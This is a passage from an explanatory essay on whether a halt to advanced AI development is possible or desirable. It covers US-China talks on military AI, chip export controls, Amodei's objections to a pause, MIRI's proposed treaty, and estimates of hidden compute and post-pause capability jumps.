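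Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hopeful before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement includes this promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

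*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Chip restrictions may give the United States something to trade for a treaty, but they also push China to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they try to make their own. The more they succeed, the less inspectors will learn from Nvidia's sales records, and the more inspectors will depend on access to Chinese factories.

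Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Trump said in Shenzhen that people had to "watch" AI and be careful with it, but he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out a treaty like MIRI's. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027.

### Whether a halt is possible or desirable

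In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to an American pause of many years, but a weaker one to a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can enforce. His confidence in safety matters more, because it contradicts the central claim in the case for a halt. He would stop if he came to think that safe development was impossible, so his rule lets companies continue while the evidence is unclear. Supporters of a halt want companies to stop until they can show that safe development is possible. Amodei's rule also leaves the judgement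 to a company that would lose a great deal of money by stopping.

Shapira argues in *Why I'm Happy the Government Banned Fable* that the US government showed it could pause AI when it banned the model Fable, although he thought the government's reasons were foolish. The ban is evidence that officials can act against a single product. It is much weaker evidence that they could halt the whole industry, and Anthropic was releasing new versions of Fable by the autumn.

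MIRI acknowledges that a halt under its treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It also sees some danger that authoritarian governments would abuse the controls, though it sees more danger in the present course.

How much benefit is worth giving up depends partly on whose benefit counts. Suppose that safe AI would bring $N$ years of large benefits, and that a delay of $D$ years lowers the chance of losing them all by $\Delta p$. The delay is worthwhile, roughly, if

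$$\Delta p > \frac{D}{N}.$$

To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point if we count a thousand years of benefits, but by 20 points if we count only the 50 years that people alive today might enjoy. Both figures would be lower if the calculation included the lives that a catastrophe would end.

The AI Futures Project replies that its slowdown would hardly feel slow. In Plan A, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These figures depend on the assumption that genius-level AI would transform the economy almost at once, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. MIRI can't make the same reply, because its treaty would stop companies from building genius-level AI.

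A government might also train a model in secret. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors couldn't find, China would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, in under four years the hidden chips could match what all of China's chips can do today. The Project is therefore counting on the treaty to slow research a great deal while also making the results public.

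The last objection is that a pause could end in a sudden leap. The Epoch AI figures used earlier put annual growth at 3.6-fold for physical computing and 3.0-fold for software efficiency. If companies stopped training for two years but both trends continued, their first new models could use about 117 times as much effective compute as their last ones. Without a pause, companies would reach the same level through a series of models, and testers could examine each one. If governments also froze the supply of chips, the increase would be ninefold. Both trends would probably slow during a real pause, since companies would have less reason to buy chips and fewer chances to test new algorithms at full scale.

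Plan A tries to avoid this leap by controlling chip production and raising its ceiling gradually. Its designers reject an indefinite halt partly because they expect any treaty to collapse eventually. Astral Codex Ten points to the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years, and to New START, the American-Russian arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Some supporters of a longer halt would dismantle the most advanced chip factories, so that a country leaving the treaty would need years to restart. That would make a collapse less dangerous but also make a small hidden stock of chips much more valuable to whoever kept it.
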